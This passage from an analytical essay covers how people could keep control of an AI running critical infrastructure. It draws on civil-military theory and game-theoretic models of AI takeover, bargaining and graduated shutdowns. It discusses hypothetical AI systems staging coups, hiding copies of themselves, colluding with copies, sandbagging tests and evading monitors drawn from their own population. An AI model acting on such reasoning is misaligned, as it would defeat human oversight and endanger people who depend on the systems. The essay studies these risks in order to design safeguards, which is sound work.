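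Gruetzemacher groups these steps into three classes. The mildest affects no more than one data centre. The next shuts down groups of data centres, networks or robots. The most severe shuts down power and production, which could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water. He proposes that the damage needed to trigger each class should roughly equal the damage the response would do. This rule compares L with D but leaves out P and s, so it works only when people are nearly certain of the danger and of the remedy. For the most severe class, he does require very high confidence.

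An automatic breaker needs particular care where people depend on the system. If a breaker tripped at every alarm in the example at D = 60, the expected harm would be 3.7 units, compared with 2 with no alarm, because the false alarms would do more damage than the bad systems. Gruetzemacher accepts that this generally makes breakers unsuitable for the most severe class. He also wants a breaker to disconnect the system by default if someone has tampered with it. That is sound for a research cluster, but on the dependent grid it would give a saboteur an easy way to cause a blackout.

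US legislators have taken up the idea of graduated stops. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown first and a shutdown only as a last resort. Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman who introduced it with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, complains that there is now no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". The bill's other possible measures include suspending the AI and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill also mentions the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

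Moving to an earlier version could preserve most of the service with little disruption, but that version might have the same fault if it came from training that both versions shared. The grid authority would also have to check that the old version could still handle the current number of batteries and car chargers.

OpenAI worked in the opposite order after the Hugging Face incident. It immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. Many Astra workloads were still waiting in August. Stopping broadly and restarting in stages avoids leaving a suspect system running after a warning. This requires D to be low enough that the first, widest stop is bearable. OpenAI says that even its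 own changes caused great cost and long delays to research.

Gruetzemacher points out that restarting too early, by lifting the restrictions before removing the threat, puts people back where they began, and that a hostile system might have hidden copies of itself to wait for that moment. The authority must therefore count the whole investigation in D, not just the first hours without the system. Dispatchers might be able to keep a grid running for a day, but it might fail long before inspectors finished a month's work.

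## Would a powerful protector stay loyal?

The stopping rule used a fixed chance of defection (P). But a capable system with aims of its own might behave well or badly depending on what it stood to gain, so P could change with circumstances. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in armies, called the *guardianship dilemma*. A force strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it.

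Machiavelli described this problem in *The Prince*, written around 1513, when Italian states hired mercenary captains to fight their wars. He argued that a capable captain was unreliable because he would pursue his own greatness by oppressing either his employer or people his employer wished to leave alone, while an incapable one would usually lose the war. Mercenaries also served readily in peacetime and ran away when war came, so years of quiet service were little evidence of loyalty. Machiavelli thought borrowing a foreign army was no better, because "losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive". He advised princes to command in person and republics to send their own citizens. Neither remedy would help the grid authority after fifteen years, because by then no human team can do the system's job.

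In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), the political scientist Peter Feaver restated the problem for modern democracies, saying that civilians want a military strong enough to do anything they ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. His book *Armed Servants* (2003) treats obedience as partly a calculation by soldiers about whether civilians will catch and punish them for misbehaving. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), he stressed norms, especially the norm that civilians in a democracy have "the right to be wrong". An officer who accepts that norm obeys a lawful order even when he is sure it is a mistake.

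A protector can pose this problem without weapons. Rosa Brooks argues in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that focusing narrowly on the military can hide newer means of coercion that technology has made possible. An AI system that can cut off a city's power has one of these means.

### A general's calculation

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reduces the problem to a ruler and a general. The ruler picks the general and gives him troops and weapons, and the general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. After that, an outside threat arrives, such as an invasion or a rebellion, and whoever is in charge must defeat it. A coup does not remove the threat. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president, Amadou Toumani Touré, in March 2012, the country still faced the Tuareg rebellion that had begun before the coup.

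| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The military resources that the ruler gives the general |
| θ | The general's competence, where the ruler's own is 1 |
| T | The size of the outside threat |
| b | What the general's place under the present ruler is worth to him, where 0 is death or prison and 1 is ruling the country |
| c | What it costs the general to attempt a coup, on the same scale as b |

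A contest function gives each side's chance of winning a fight. If a commander of competence θ has resources m₁ and the opponent has resources m₂, the commander wins with probability

$$p = \frac{\theta m_1}{\theta m_1+m_2}$$

Competence multiplies resources, so θm is the effective strength of the general's army. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. An army with a strength of 4 would defeat the guards four times in five and an outside threat with a strength of 16 one time in five.

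A loyal general receives b if he defeats the threat and nothing if he loses. A general who attempts a coup must beat both the guards and the threat to receive 1, and he pays c whatever happens. He stays loyal if

$$\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+T}\,b \;\ge\; \frac{\theta m}{\theta m+1}\cdot\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+T}-c$$

Solving for T gives the smallest threat that keeps him loyal:

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{\theta m}{c}\left[\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+1}-(b+c)\right]$$

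Suppose that b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. A general with an army of strength 1 stays loyal if the threat is at least 1. With an army of strength 4, he stays loyal only if the threat is at least 16. At a threat of 16, loyalty is worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.2 − c = 0.06, so he is indifferent. Any larger threat makes loyalty the better choice.

### Why a grave threat can help the ruler

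Desch (1999) argues in *Civilian Control of the Military* that a dangerous world makes armies easier to control, not harder, as many writers have assumed. He traces that assumption to Harold Lasswell. In Desch's case studies, civilians controlled their armies most easily when the main threats came from abroad, and least easily when they came from within the country. He thinks civilian control weakened in both the United States and Russia after the Cold War ended.

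McMahon and Slantchev's model suggests that a general may stay loyal under a grave threat because taking over a country is worth little to him if an enemy then destroys him. A graver threat reduces what he can gain from a coup, while what he loses by attempting one stays the same. With an army of strength 4 and a threat of 4, he expects to gain 0.3 from a coup and 0.15 from loyalty. With the same army and a threat of 36, he expects to lose from a coup and to gain 0.03 from loyalty. But he then has only a one in ten chance of defeating the enemy, so his loyalty will probably not save the ruler.

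In the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by keeping her general's army weaker. Against a threat of 4, she would have to limit the army's strength to about 1.7, which would give it a 30% chance of defeating the threat, compared with 50% for an army of strength 4. Coups never happen in the model when both sides know the size of the threat. But there were 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, so the dilemma must have some other source.

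### When the general knows more than the ruler

For McMahon and Slantchev, that source is the general's better information. Armies specialise in judging threats, so a general may know how serious a threat is while the ruler has to guess.

Suppose that the threat is either 4 or 16, and only the general knows which. If the ruler prepares for 16 by building an army of strength 4, the general will stay loyal when the threat is 16. When it is 4, he will attempt a coup, which will succeed four times in five. If she builds an army of strength 1.7 instead, he will stay loyal either way, but his chance of defeating a threat of 16 will be only about 10%. McMahon and Slantchev show that an uncertain ruler who bets that the threat is large may still hold back some resources for fear of a coup. Her army can then be too weak for a large threat but strong enough to overthrow her if the threat is small.

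The general may have no reason to correct her. The doctoral dissertation *Protecting the State* (McMahon, 2015) points out that an army may misreport a threat when the truth would bring restrictions. Rulers know this, so they are likely to doubt even honest reports. They can set up separate intelligence services, but these do not always solve the problem. McMahon's example is Egypt under Nasser, where poor relations between civilian and military leaders led to a bad assessment of the threat before the Six-Day War of 1967.

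A threat can also end suddenly. If an army has strength 4 and its enemy makes peace, a coup becomes worth 0.7 to the general and loyalty only 0.3. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that some rulers may therefore prefer to keep a rivalry going. Defeating the enemy also removes the danger that kept the protector loyal.

The evidence for the model is indirect. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies in which coups were less likely during wars and crises, as the model predicts. But an army at war also has fewer opportunities to plot, and a crisis may unite the country behind its ruler. They were also able to trace the later careers of 23 of the 27 men who served in Saddam Hussein's high command in 1987 and 1988, the last two years of Iraq's war with Iran. Saddam retained or promoted 19 of the 23, which fits the prediction that rulers want competent generals and control them by limiting their resources.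 McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence only suggestive, and it concerns a single ruler.

### An army that stands aside

In this model, the general fights the outside threat even when he expects to lose. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, objects that the general can also be disloyal by letting a popular uprising or rebellion succeed. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. A competent army therefore has little reason to save the ruler, even if it would never stage a coup.

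Adding the option to stand aside to McMahon and Slantchev's model can mean that the general never defends the ruler. Suppose he receives 0.1 from the next regime if he stands aside without fighting. With an army of strength 4, he prefers fighting loyally to standing aside only if the threat is 8 or less, and he prefers loyalty to a coup only if the threat is 16 or more. No threat meets both conditions, so he is never loyal. He attempts a coup when the threat is below 12 and stands aside when it is above 12.

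If the general could expect only 0.03 from the next regime, he would fight loyally against threats between 16 and 36. This agrees with Paine's conclusion that a competent army stays loyal only against a radical movement that endangers the whole elite, so the general must believe that he will fall with the ruler if he is to stay loyal.

### What changes when the protector is an AI

Nobody has tested these models on AI systems, so applying them to AI relies on reasoning alone. They are relevant only to a system that has aims and acts on what it expects to gain, not to one that fails by accident.

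Suppose a country needs an AI to design vaccines and distribute medicine during a pandemic. A general must survive the enemy to enjoy power, but the virus can't infect the AI. If the AI's prospects don't depend on how the pandemic turns out, its severity doesn't affect the AI's choice. With the same numbers as before and a strength of 4, taking over is worth 0.7 and loyalty 0.3. The AI would stay loyal only if its chance of overcoming people's defences were 40% or less. If its reward for loyalty came from people who might not survive, a worse pandemic would make loyalty even less attractive.

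If the enemy in a war bombed data centres, the AI's position would be more like the general's. Even then, the enemy might prefer to capture the AI and use it, which would give the AI the kind of future that Paine's competent armies expect. The AI could also stand aside without openly refusing to help. If a vaccine arrived two months late, people might not know whether the AI had held back or the problem had been hard. An AI that needed people to keep its power stations running would lose more if they died.

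In McMahon and Slantchev's model, trouble arises in the exceptional case where the protector is better informed than the ruler, but an AI protector would normally be better informed. The grid authority learns about most dangers to the grid from the AI system. An emergency could widen this gap in knowledge. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that military pressure encourages states to give AI systems more information, control and autonomy. Sending a general more tanks makes him stronger, but giving an AI access to a government's military communications also gives it knowledge that people may lack the time or ability to use.

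People can narrow the gap by measuring the threat themselves, which doesn't require understanding the AI. A health ministry can count hospital admissions, and a grid authority can put its own instruments on the power lines. But the ruler in the model also knows the general's competence, his reward for loyalty and the cost of a coup, whereas the authority can only estimate the equivalents for its AI. So even a country that knew exactly how serious a threat was could not rely on the model's result that coups never happen.

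An AI's competence can also change quickly. If an update doubled θ while the system's permissions stayed the same, its strength would rise from 4 to 8, and the threat needed to keep it loyal would rise from 16 to 39. An authority that reviewed only the system's permissions would miss both increases.

A coup could be easier for copies of one AI than for human officers. The copies might share the same aims and act together without persuasion, while human plotters must recruit other officers in secret, and any of them might talk. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could argue that advanced AI is safe, compares the problem to making a government resistant to coups. It proposes an AI police force whose members earn rewards for proving that other systems have misbehaved. It also suggests training systems to have different goals, so that they have less reason to conspire. This approach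 works only if people can predict when the systems would cooperate with one another.

An AI with a hidden copy elsewhere might also risk less by rebelling than a general, who could lose his life. If that reduced the cost of an attempt (c) from 0.1 to 0.01, the threat needed to keep a protector of strength 4 loyal would rise from 16 to 196. But copies help people too. Unlike a ruler with a general, an operator can put copies of an AI through a thousand simulated wars to see what they do, and can restore an earlier version if the AI becomes ambitious. A system that recognised the tests could still behave well in all of them, though.

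Retraining gives people another advantage over a ruler, who can dismiss a general but cannot change his aims. But a system that cared about keeping its present aims might be less loyal if it expected to lose them eventually, because its future under human control would be worth less to it. If that value, b, fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the threat needed for loyalty would rise from 16 to 22.

People's greatest potential advantage is that developers try to choose an AI's aims. McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would seize power if success were certain, which means that b + c is less than 1. That may be true of ambitious officers, but it need not be true of an AI. If b were 0.7, a system of strength 4 would stay loyal whatever the threat. If b were 0.9 or more, it would stay loyal however strong it became. Developers who gave a system such aims would escape the dilemma, but users might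 not be able to tell from tests whether they had such a system or one with a b of 0.3.

### Norms and punishments

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents cannot go to prison and can only simulate being moved by honour, sacrifice or commitment to a cause. If so, "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense.

That may be true of an AI's feelings, but the country needs reliable conduct. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general is loyal if he decides against a coup, whatever he feels. The argument applies more strongly to norms like the one Feaver describes. Over a long career among people who share that norm, an officer learns to respect civilians' right to be wrong. Developers can train an AI to defer to people, but tests reveal little about whether it would still defer if it was confident they were wrong and could overrule them.

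An operator can punish an AI that misbehaves by shutting it down or retraining it, and this could deter a system that wanted to avoid either. But deterrence works only if the operator is willing to act, and an authority that depends heavily on its system may be right to leave it running even after an alarm. A system that understood this would have little reason to fear a shutdown for minor misconduct. A government can threaten a disobedient general with dismissal more convincingly, because it can usually replace the general with another officer.

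### Loyal to whom?

Citizens sometimes benefit when soldiers are disloyal to their ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human security forces help keep governments connected to human values. If a government harms the people from whom it recruits its soldiers, the army may stage a coup or let others overthrow the government. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken these checks. A perfectly obedient AI army would solve the ruler's dilemma but could leave citizens defenceless against the ruler.

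Whoever controls the AI may not be the lawful ruler. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use advanced AI internally, warns that someone with primary control of such a system could use it to stage a coup. The system might follow illegal instructions because of hidden loyalties, or help its controller hack into automated weapons. A government that relied on a company's AI for defence would therefore have to trust the operator as well as the system.

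One possible answer is an AI that judges which orders deserve obedience, as a conscientious officer does when he refuses to fire on a crowd. Such an AI would have more discretion, so its aims would matter more. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses the political theorist Robert Dahl's case against rule by superior experts. Dahl thought it practically impossible for anyone to have the knowledge and virtue that such rulers would need. A superintelligent AI might know enough, but that would not show that it was virtuous enough.

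An AI could have narrower discretion, with permission to refuse an order to cause harm but not to replace the people who gave it. The AI running the imaginary grid would refuse to cut off a province in a political quarrel and would keep supplying everyone. Soldiers who refuse to shoot can put down their guns, but if the grid AI stopped work in protest, the province would lose power anyway.

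## Are people safer if the AI needs them too?

An AI system that depends on people has a reason not to harm them, whatever its aims. The grid authority's system runs on electricity from power stations that people maintain and on chips that people make, so if those people died, the system would soon stop. This protection covers only the people the system needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Even those people could end up worse off than they were before AI.

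### What an AI needs people for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. In a blog post replying to him, the research group AI Impacts argued that an AI that killed everyone today would probably be killing itself, because it depends on people for power and hardware. Power stations need operators and spare parts. The processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.

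A very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself. But unless it practised first, its future would depend on skills it had never tried. People would probably notice it practising, because it is much easier to detect an AI making chips than one lying about its aims. It could also try to persuade or force the engineers to work for it, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries.

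The argument is strongest when the threat is the sudden killing of everyone, and weaker for anything milder. An AI that needs chip engineers in one country does not need forty million electricity customers in another. The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its future, and it does not cover accidents. One commenter objected that the post overlooks obvious ways for an AI to ease these problems, and said the interesting question is how long an AI would need people. Stockpiled chips and robots that could do simple repairs might shorten that time considerably.

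### How need becomes bargaining power

If people and the AI need each other, how they divide the gains depends on each side's *outside option*, which is what it would have if cooperation ended. Suppose that together they produce 100 units of value a year, which people take as cheap electricity and the AI takes as computing power for its own aims. Each side gets its outside option plus half of what remains after both outside options are subtracted from the 100 units.

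In the early years, the dispatchers can still run the grid, so people have an outside option of 60. The AI can do nothing without people, so its outside option is 0. They split the remaining 40 equally, which gives people 80 and the AI 20.

Later, robots maintain the power stations and make the chips, and the AI could get 60 on its own. The dispatchers have retired, so people alone would get 10. The two sides split the remaining 30 evenly, which gives people 25 and the AI 75. Nobody has attacked anyone, and both sides still do better together than apart. But people now get less than half of the 60 they could once have had without AI.

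Under this rule, people's share is half the total plus half the difference between the two outside options. So of the 55 units people lost, they lost 25 because their own fallback was gone and 30 because the AI had become more independent. If the country had kept enough dispatchers for an outside option of 30, it would get 35 units instead of 25.

Each side's outside option also depends on what the other side could do to it. If people could damage the robots' factories badly enough to cut the AI's outside option from 60 to 20, people's share would rise from 25 to 45. This applies even without formal negotiations, as long as each side's conduct affects what the other gets.

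### When robots replace the suppliers

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) develops this idea into a general model. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. Human-AI mutualism therefore requires that people end up better off than they were before AI, which is a stricter condition than preferring peace to war.

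In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, all of which belonged to people before AI. The AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so people can now live as well as before on a smaller share. Call that share h. Let n be the fraction of the AI's output that it would lose without people's help, and k the fraction that people could destroy if the two sides failed to agree. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them as well off as before only if

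$$h < n + k$$

If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, h is one third. People are then safe from decline only while n and k together exceed a third. Once robots have taken over enough work to reduce n to 0.2, people would need to be able to destroy more than 13% of the AI's output to stay safe. k shrinks as the AI becomes more productive, because the same sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of a larger output. If people have only k left, the relationship is no longer a mutualism, because the AI would do better without them.

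The AI's capability does not appear in the formula. A more capable AI gains more from working with people, but it could also achieve more alone, and the two effects cancel out. A highly capable system that needs human technicians could therefore be safer for people than a less capable one with its own robots. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still need people, as well as how capable they are.

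Meeting the condition makes a good bargain possible but does not guarantee one. An AI with enough bargaining power will pay people only what keeps them working or what they could get by refusing, whichever is more. In Mohseni's main illustration, where h is one third, a good bargain remains possible until the AI can produce two thirds of its output alone. But people already fall below their old standard of living when it can produce about one third alone, because its bargaining power also grows as it becomes less dependent on them.

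Mohseni mentions two cases in which partners lost their usefulness. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work, and the number of American horses and mules collapsed once farmers had tractors.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AI will need people less and less. Mohseni does not prove this and accepts that AI's dependence on people might never end if new tasks for them kept appearing. That dependence would end if AI could do all human work, or if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. AI Impacts points out that a robot with hands as good as a person's would still have to learn each trade, so AI's need for people (n) could fall slowly.

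### How much would the AI have to care?

When the AI no longer needs or fears people, they can stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Let w be the weight that the AI gives to people's well-being, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for caring about nothing else. K is what the AI would achieve with all the resources, measured on a scale where people's well-being was 0.63 before AI and can never exceed 1. Leaving people the share h costs the AI Kh of its own goal, so it will do so only if

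$$w > \frac{Kh}{Kh+0.63}$$

With h at one third, the AI must give people a weight of at least 0.35 when K is 1, 0.84 when K is 10, and 0.98 when K is 100. The exact figures mean little, since they depend on how one compares an AI's goals with human well-being. But if the AI can always find a use for more resources, the required weight approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable.

An AI with limited wants would not have to care about people nearly as much. Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of values. When the AI needed people little, had strong bargaining power and could do them great harm, the typical weight required was 0.98 if the value of its goals grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it did not. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an AI's wants have a limit, which the model cannot determine.

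One caring AI might not be enough either. Suppose aligned systems give people 30% of their resources, misaligned systems keep everything, and systems with more resources spread faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate half of what each one has, a misaligned system loses 25% on average. That is less than the 30% an aligned system gives away, so the misaligned systems take over.

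If monitors catch 90%, the average loss is 45% and misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they catch a smaller share as misalignment spreads. Once more than a third of the systems are misaligned, those systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Why an early promise may not hold

People might try to settle the terms while the AI still needs them. In the early bargain, they got 80 and the AI got 20. If further development raised the total to 200, raised the AI's outside option to 120 and cut people's to 10, the same rule would give people 45 and the AI 155.

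People who foresaw this would halt development and keep their 80. Both sides would do better if development continued and the AI gave people 90 and kept 110. The AI could sincerely promise this split, but once it was strong it could renegotiate and take 155. People would have no reason to believe the promise, so both sides would miss out on the gains.

Mohseni proves a general version of this result and finds two ways to avoid it. The first is a device that binds the AI to the agreed terms. People have the best chance of building one while they can still halt development, but it would have to keep working later, when the AI may be able to get around it. The second is to align the AI well enough that it would offer good terms anyway.

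A moderate amount of alignment can make matters worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, when the AI did not care about people at all, they halted development in 65% of the future conditions considered, even though both sides could have gained from continuing. The figure rose to 86% when the AI gave people's interests a weight of 0.8, because it gave them such good terms at the start that they had more to lose by continuing. The needless halts disappeared only when the weight was very close to 1.

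The threat of a halt also gives the AI a reason to hide what it can do. If people would stop any system they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one could gain by deliberately doing badly on tests, as long as it was unlikely to be caught and hiding had few other drawbacks. Catching a system doing this would not show that its aims were bad. Mohseni therefore advises against halting a system for its capability alone.

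### Which people does dependence protect?

The AI may need human technicians without needing any particular ones. Suppose technicians in either of two towns could maintain its computers, and a town is left with 10 if the AI refuses to deal with it. When one town asks for 40, the other can offer to do the work for 39, and they go on undercutting each other until the price reaches 10. The AI could depend entirely on human maintenance and still pay a town little more than it would have had without a deal.

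The towns could avoid this by bargaining together, if neither made a separate deal. A group that alone controls something essential, such as advanced chips, has a much stronger position. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI does not care about anyone, that group stays better off than before AI until the AI could produce 92% of its output without people. For everyone else to be better off than before, the AI must give people a weight of 0.81 even when it could produce only half its output alone. Much of this gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

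This makes the AI Impacts argument look less reassuring. The few companies at each step of the chip supply chain might benefit greatly from an AI's dependence on them. But if the grid country made only things the AI could buy elsewhere, it would have to hope that those companies used their position on the country's behalf.

### When would an AI prefer peace?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a starker choice, in which an AI either cooperates or seizes control. While it cooperates, it earns a reward of 1 in each period, but people may switch it off permanently with probability p. It can end that risk by taking control, at a one-off cost of C. It values each period at a fraction γ of the one before. Its gain from taking control is

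$$\Delta = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each period, control is worth 99 periods of reward before subtracting what the AI loses by taking it, and cooperation is worth about 50. The AI therefore gains by taking control unless it loses more than about 49 periods of reward in doing so. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, that threshold is below 4 periods, because a less patient AI has less to gain from a secure future.

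Saklakov concludes that a stable peace requires Δ to be negative, so that the AI strictly prefers cooperation. If the AI were indifferent, people would switch it off first to be safe. This condition is stricter than the usual definition of an equilibrium, which requires only that neither side could gain by changing course alone, but people might reasonably refuse to stake their lives on an indifferent AI. A country with a high D might have too much to lose to strike first, even if it knew that the AI would gain by taking control.

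In the model, an attempt to take control always succeeds. The AI also earns as much afterwards as before, so it doesn't need people. Peace is easier if it does need them. In the first example, an AI that could earn only half as much without people would get 49.5 from taking control, slightly less than from cooperating, even if the attempt cost nothing. If it could earn 60% as much, it would gain by taking control unless the attempt cost more than about 9.

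A higher chance of shutdown also weakens the protection people get from being needed. If the chance were 0.1% per period instead of 1%, cooperation would be worth about 91, and the AI would have to be able to get at least 92% as much alone before taking control could leave it better off.

Peace in this sense can still be a bad deal for people. In the later bargain, the AI strictly prefers to cooperate because it gets 75 by cooperating and 60 alone. This meets Saklakov's condition but leaves people with 25.

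### Can legal rights make peace pay?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that letting AI systems trade could give them more to lose from a conflict. They imagine a situation in which people and a misaligned AGI can each attack the other or leave it alone.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
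| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Promising the AI a right not to be deleted is unlikely to solve this. The right has a downside for people, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later, and the AI would know that. It also works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could make both sides prefer an arrangement in which people used the AI but did not delete it.

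Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and either side could gain 5,000 by attacking, then 1,667 exchanges are worth more than an attack.

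That calculation assumes that a distant exchange is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. But it could also defeat the argument. If each exchange counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300, and trade beats attack only if the reduction is below 0.06% per exchange. A reduction that small might be realistic with thousands of exchanges a year, but not with a few large ones.

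Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them, as a busy lawyer hires someone to do her taxes even though she could do them faster. Their example is an AI that wants to find prime numbers and pays people to look after its servers so it can use its scarce chip time for mathematics. This works if the AI is short of chips, which people do not need to survive. If it is short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. Mohseni adds that what people contribute must be worth more than the resources they need to maintain their standard of living.

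The evidence from human affairs is mildly encouraging. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But those studies concern people and states, and none of them involves a party that might soon have no use for the other.

Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid it from improving itself without human oversight and would not grant it rights to privacy or to copy itself freely. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt the AI far more than people. They accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win a conflict with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade.

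Later proposals disagree about how much control people should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need to exist, partly because this would protect them from one another. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) would balance their rights against human safety through due process, while keeping the ability to switch them off. (What people might owe an AI for its own sake is a separate question.)

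Under the bargaining rule, granting the AI rights benefits people when the total grows by more than the AI's outside option does. If owning its computers raised the AI's outside option from 0 to 20 in the early bargain and the total stayed at 100, people's share would fall from 80 to 70. If ownership also raised the total to 130, people would get 85.

### Who would enforce the bargain?

A court can make a company pay because the state is stronger than the company. If the AI became stronger than the state, something else would have to enforce its contracts. Mohseni argues that this could only be another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about people, or some constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. So the law could support a bargain while people still had leverage, but it could not replace alignment once that leverage was gone.

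This is a reason to bargain with AI systems while they are still weak. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers systems that conspire against their developers but have little chance of taking over. It proposes paying these systems to reveal their misalignment and help with safety work. In the paper's scenario, a developer never discovers that an early model is misaligned, then deploys a more dangerous successor and loses control of it. A deal with the early model might have prevented this.

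An AI that values control of the world at 100 and has a 2% chance of getting it should accept any guaranteed offer worth more than 2. If it thinks there is only an even chance that people will keep their word, the offer must be worth more than 4, which is still small. With the same doubt, an AI with a 60% chance of taking over would want 120, which is more than control of the world is worth to it, so people could not make it an acceptable offer.

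In these early deals, people are the stronger party, and the AI has to trust them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have a great deal of control over AI systems, which makes it hard for those systems to judge what is true. A model could also mistake a real offer for another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is meant to let models recognise when a company means what it says.

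*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests relying less on promises and favouring deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. That could work well for a confession, which an AI needs to make only once. It would help the grid country much less, because people there need electricity every day.

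## How can the system be limited while it keeps running?

A country that depends on an AI system too heavily to shut it down completely can still restrict what the system does. The people who control nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem for more than 70 years. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), a statement to a US Senate committee, calls it the *always/never dilemma*. The weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy might gain by striking first. They must also never go off by accident or be used without authority.

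Measures that prevent unauthorized or mistaken use of a weapon can conflict with measures that keep it usable when needed. Coded locks stop a thief from using a weapon, but they would also stop a loyal crew that had lost contact with whoever held the code. If leaders authorize junior officers in advance to fire, an enemy cannot disarm the country by destroying its command, but a confused officer might fire by mistake. Feaver thinks no balance between the two goals stays right permanently, because threats and technology change.

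The grid authority has the same dilemma. Its system must always act when a fault threatens a national blackout, and must never cut people off without good reason. To stop a blackout from spreading, the system may have to disconnect a city within seconds. The same permission would also let it black out the city for its own purposes.

A blackout that did not involve AI shows how protective equipment can help bring down a service. On 28 April 2025, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and protective equipment began disconnecting generators. Some of those generators had been holding the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and triggered more disconnections. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and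 Spain's separation from the French and Moroccan grids. Automatic defences disconnected customers, but this could not stop a collapse that began with excessive voltage. The conflict between protecting equipment and keeping the grid running was not the whole cause, since many of the protective settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

### Narrowing what the system may do

The most direct limit is on permissions. The authority could let the system charge batteries and adjust power stations but give it no means of disconnecting a province. This works even if nobody knows the system's aims. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and officials ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among ways to improve AI security. The ranking is based on opinions, and one of the paper's authors co-founded a company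 that makes tools for overseeing such agents.

Infrastructure operators already keep some kinds of AI away from their machinery. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other bodies, operators usually run predictive models close to the equipment, for example to spot early signs of a fault. They typically use large language models in the business offices, sometimes on data copied from the plant.

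When the authority withholds a permission, the system cannot use it in an emergency either. If only a dispatcher may disconnect a city, a blackout can spread while the dispatcher decides. People can also loosen tight limits over time. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which the more tightly commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds that the commanders may not know about. An engineer who has to widen the system's permissions in every storm might eventually stop narrowing them afterward.

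Narrow permissions can also fail because small actions add up. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes giving a military AI agent a budget for actions that are hard to undo. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and when the total reaches the budget, the agent must pause until a commander authorises it to continue. With a budget of 5, the agent could take fifty actions scored at 0.1 or ten scored at 0.5. If it misses a scheduled contact with its operator, it may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. Sahoo's example is an imaginary mission by eight drones, so there is no evidence yet of how the proposal would work in the field.

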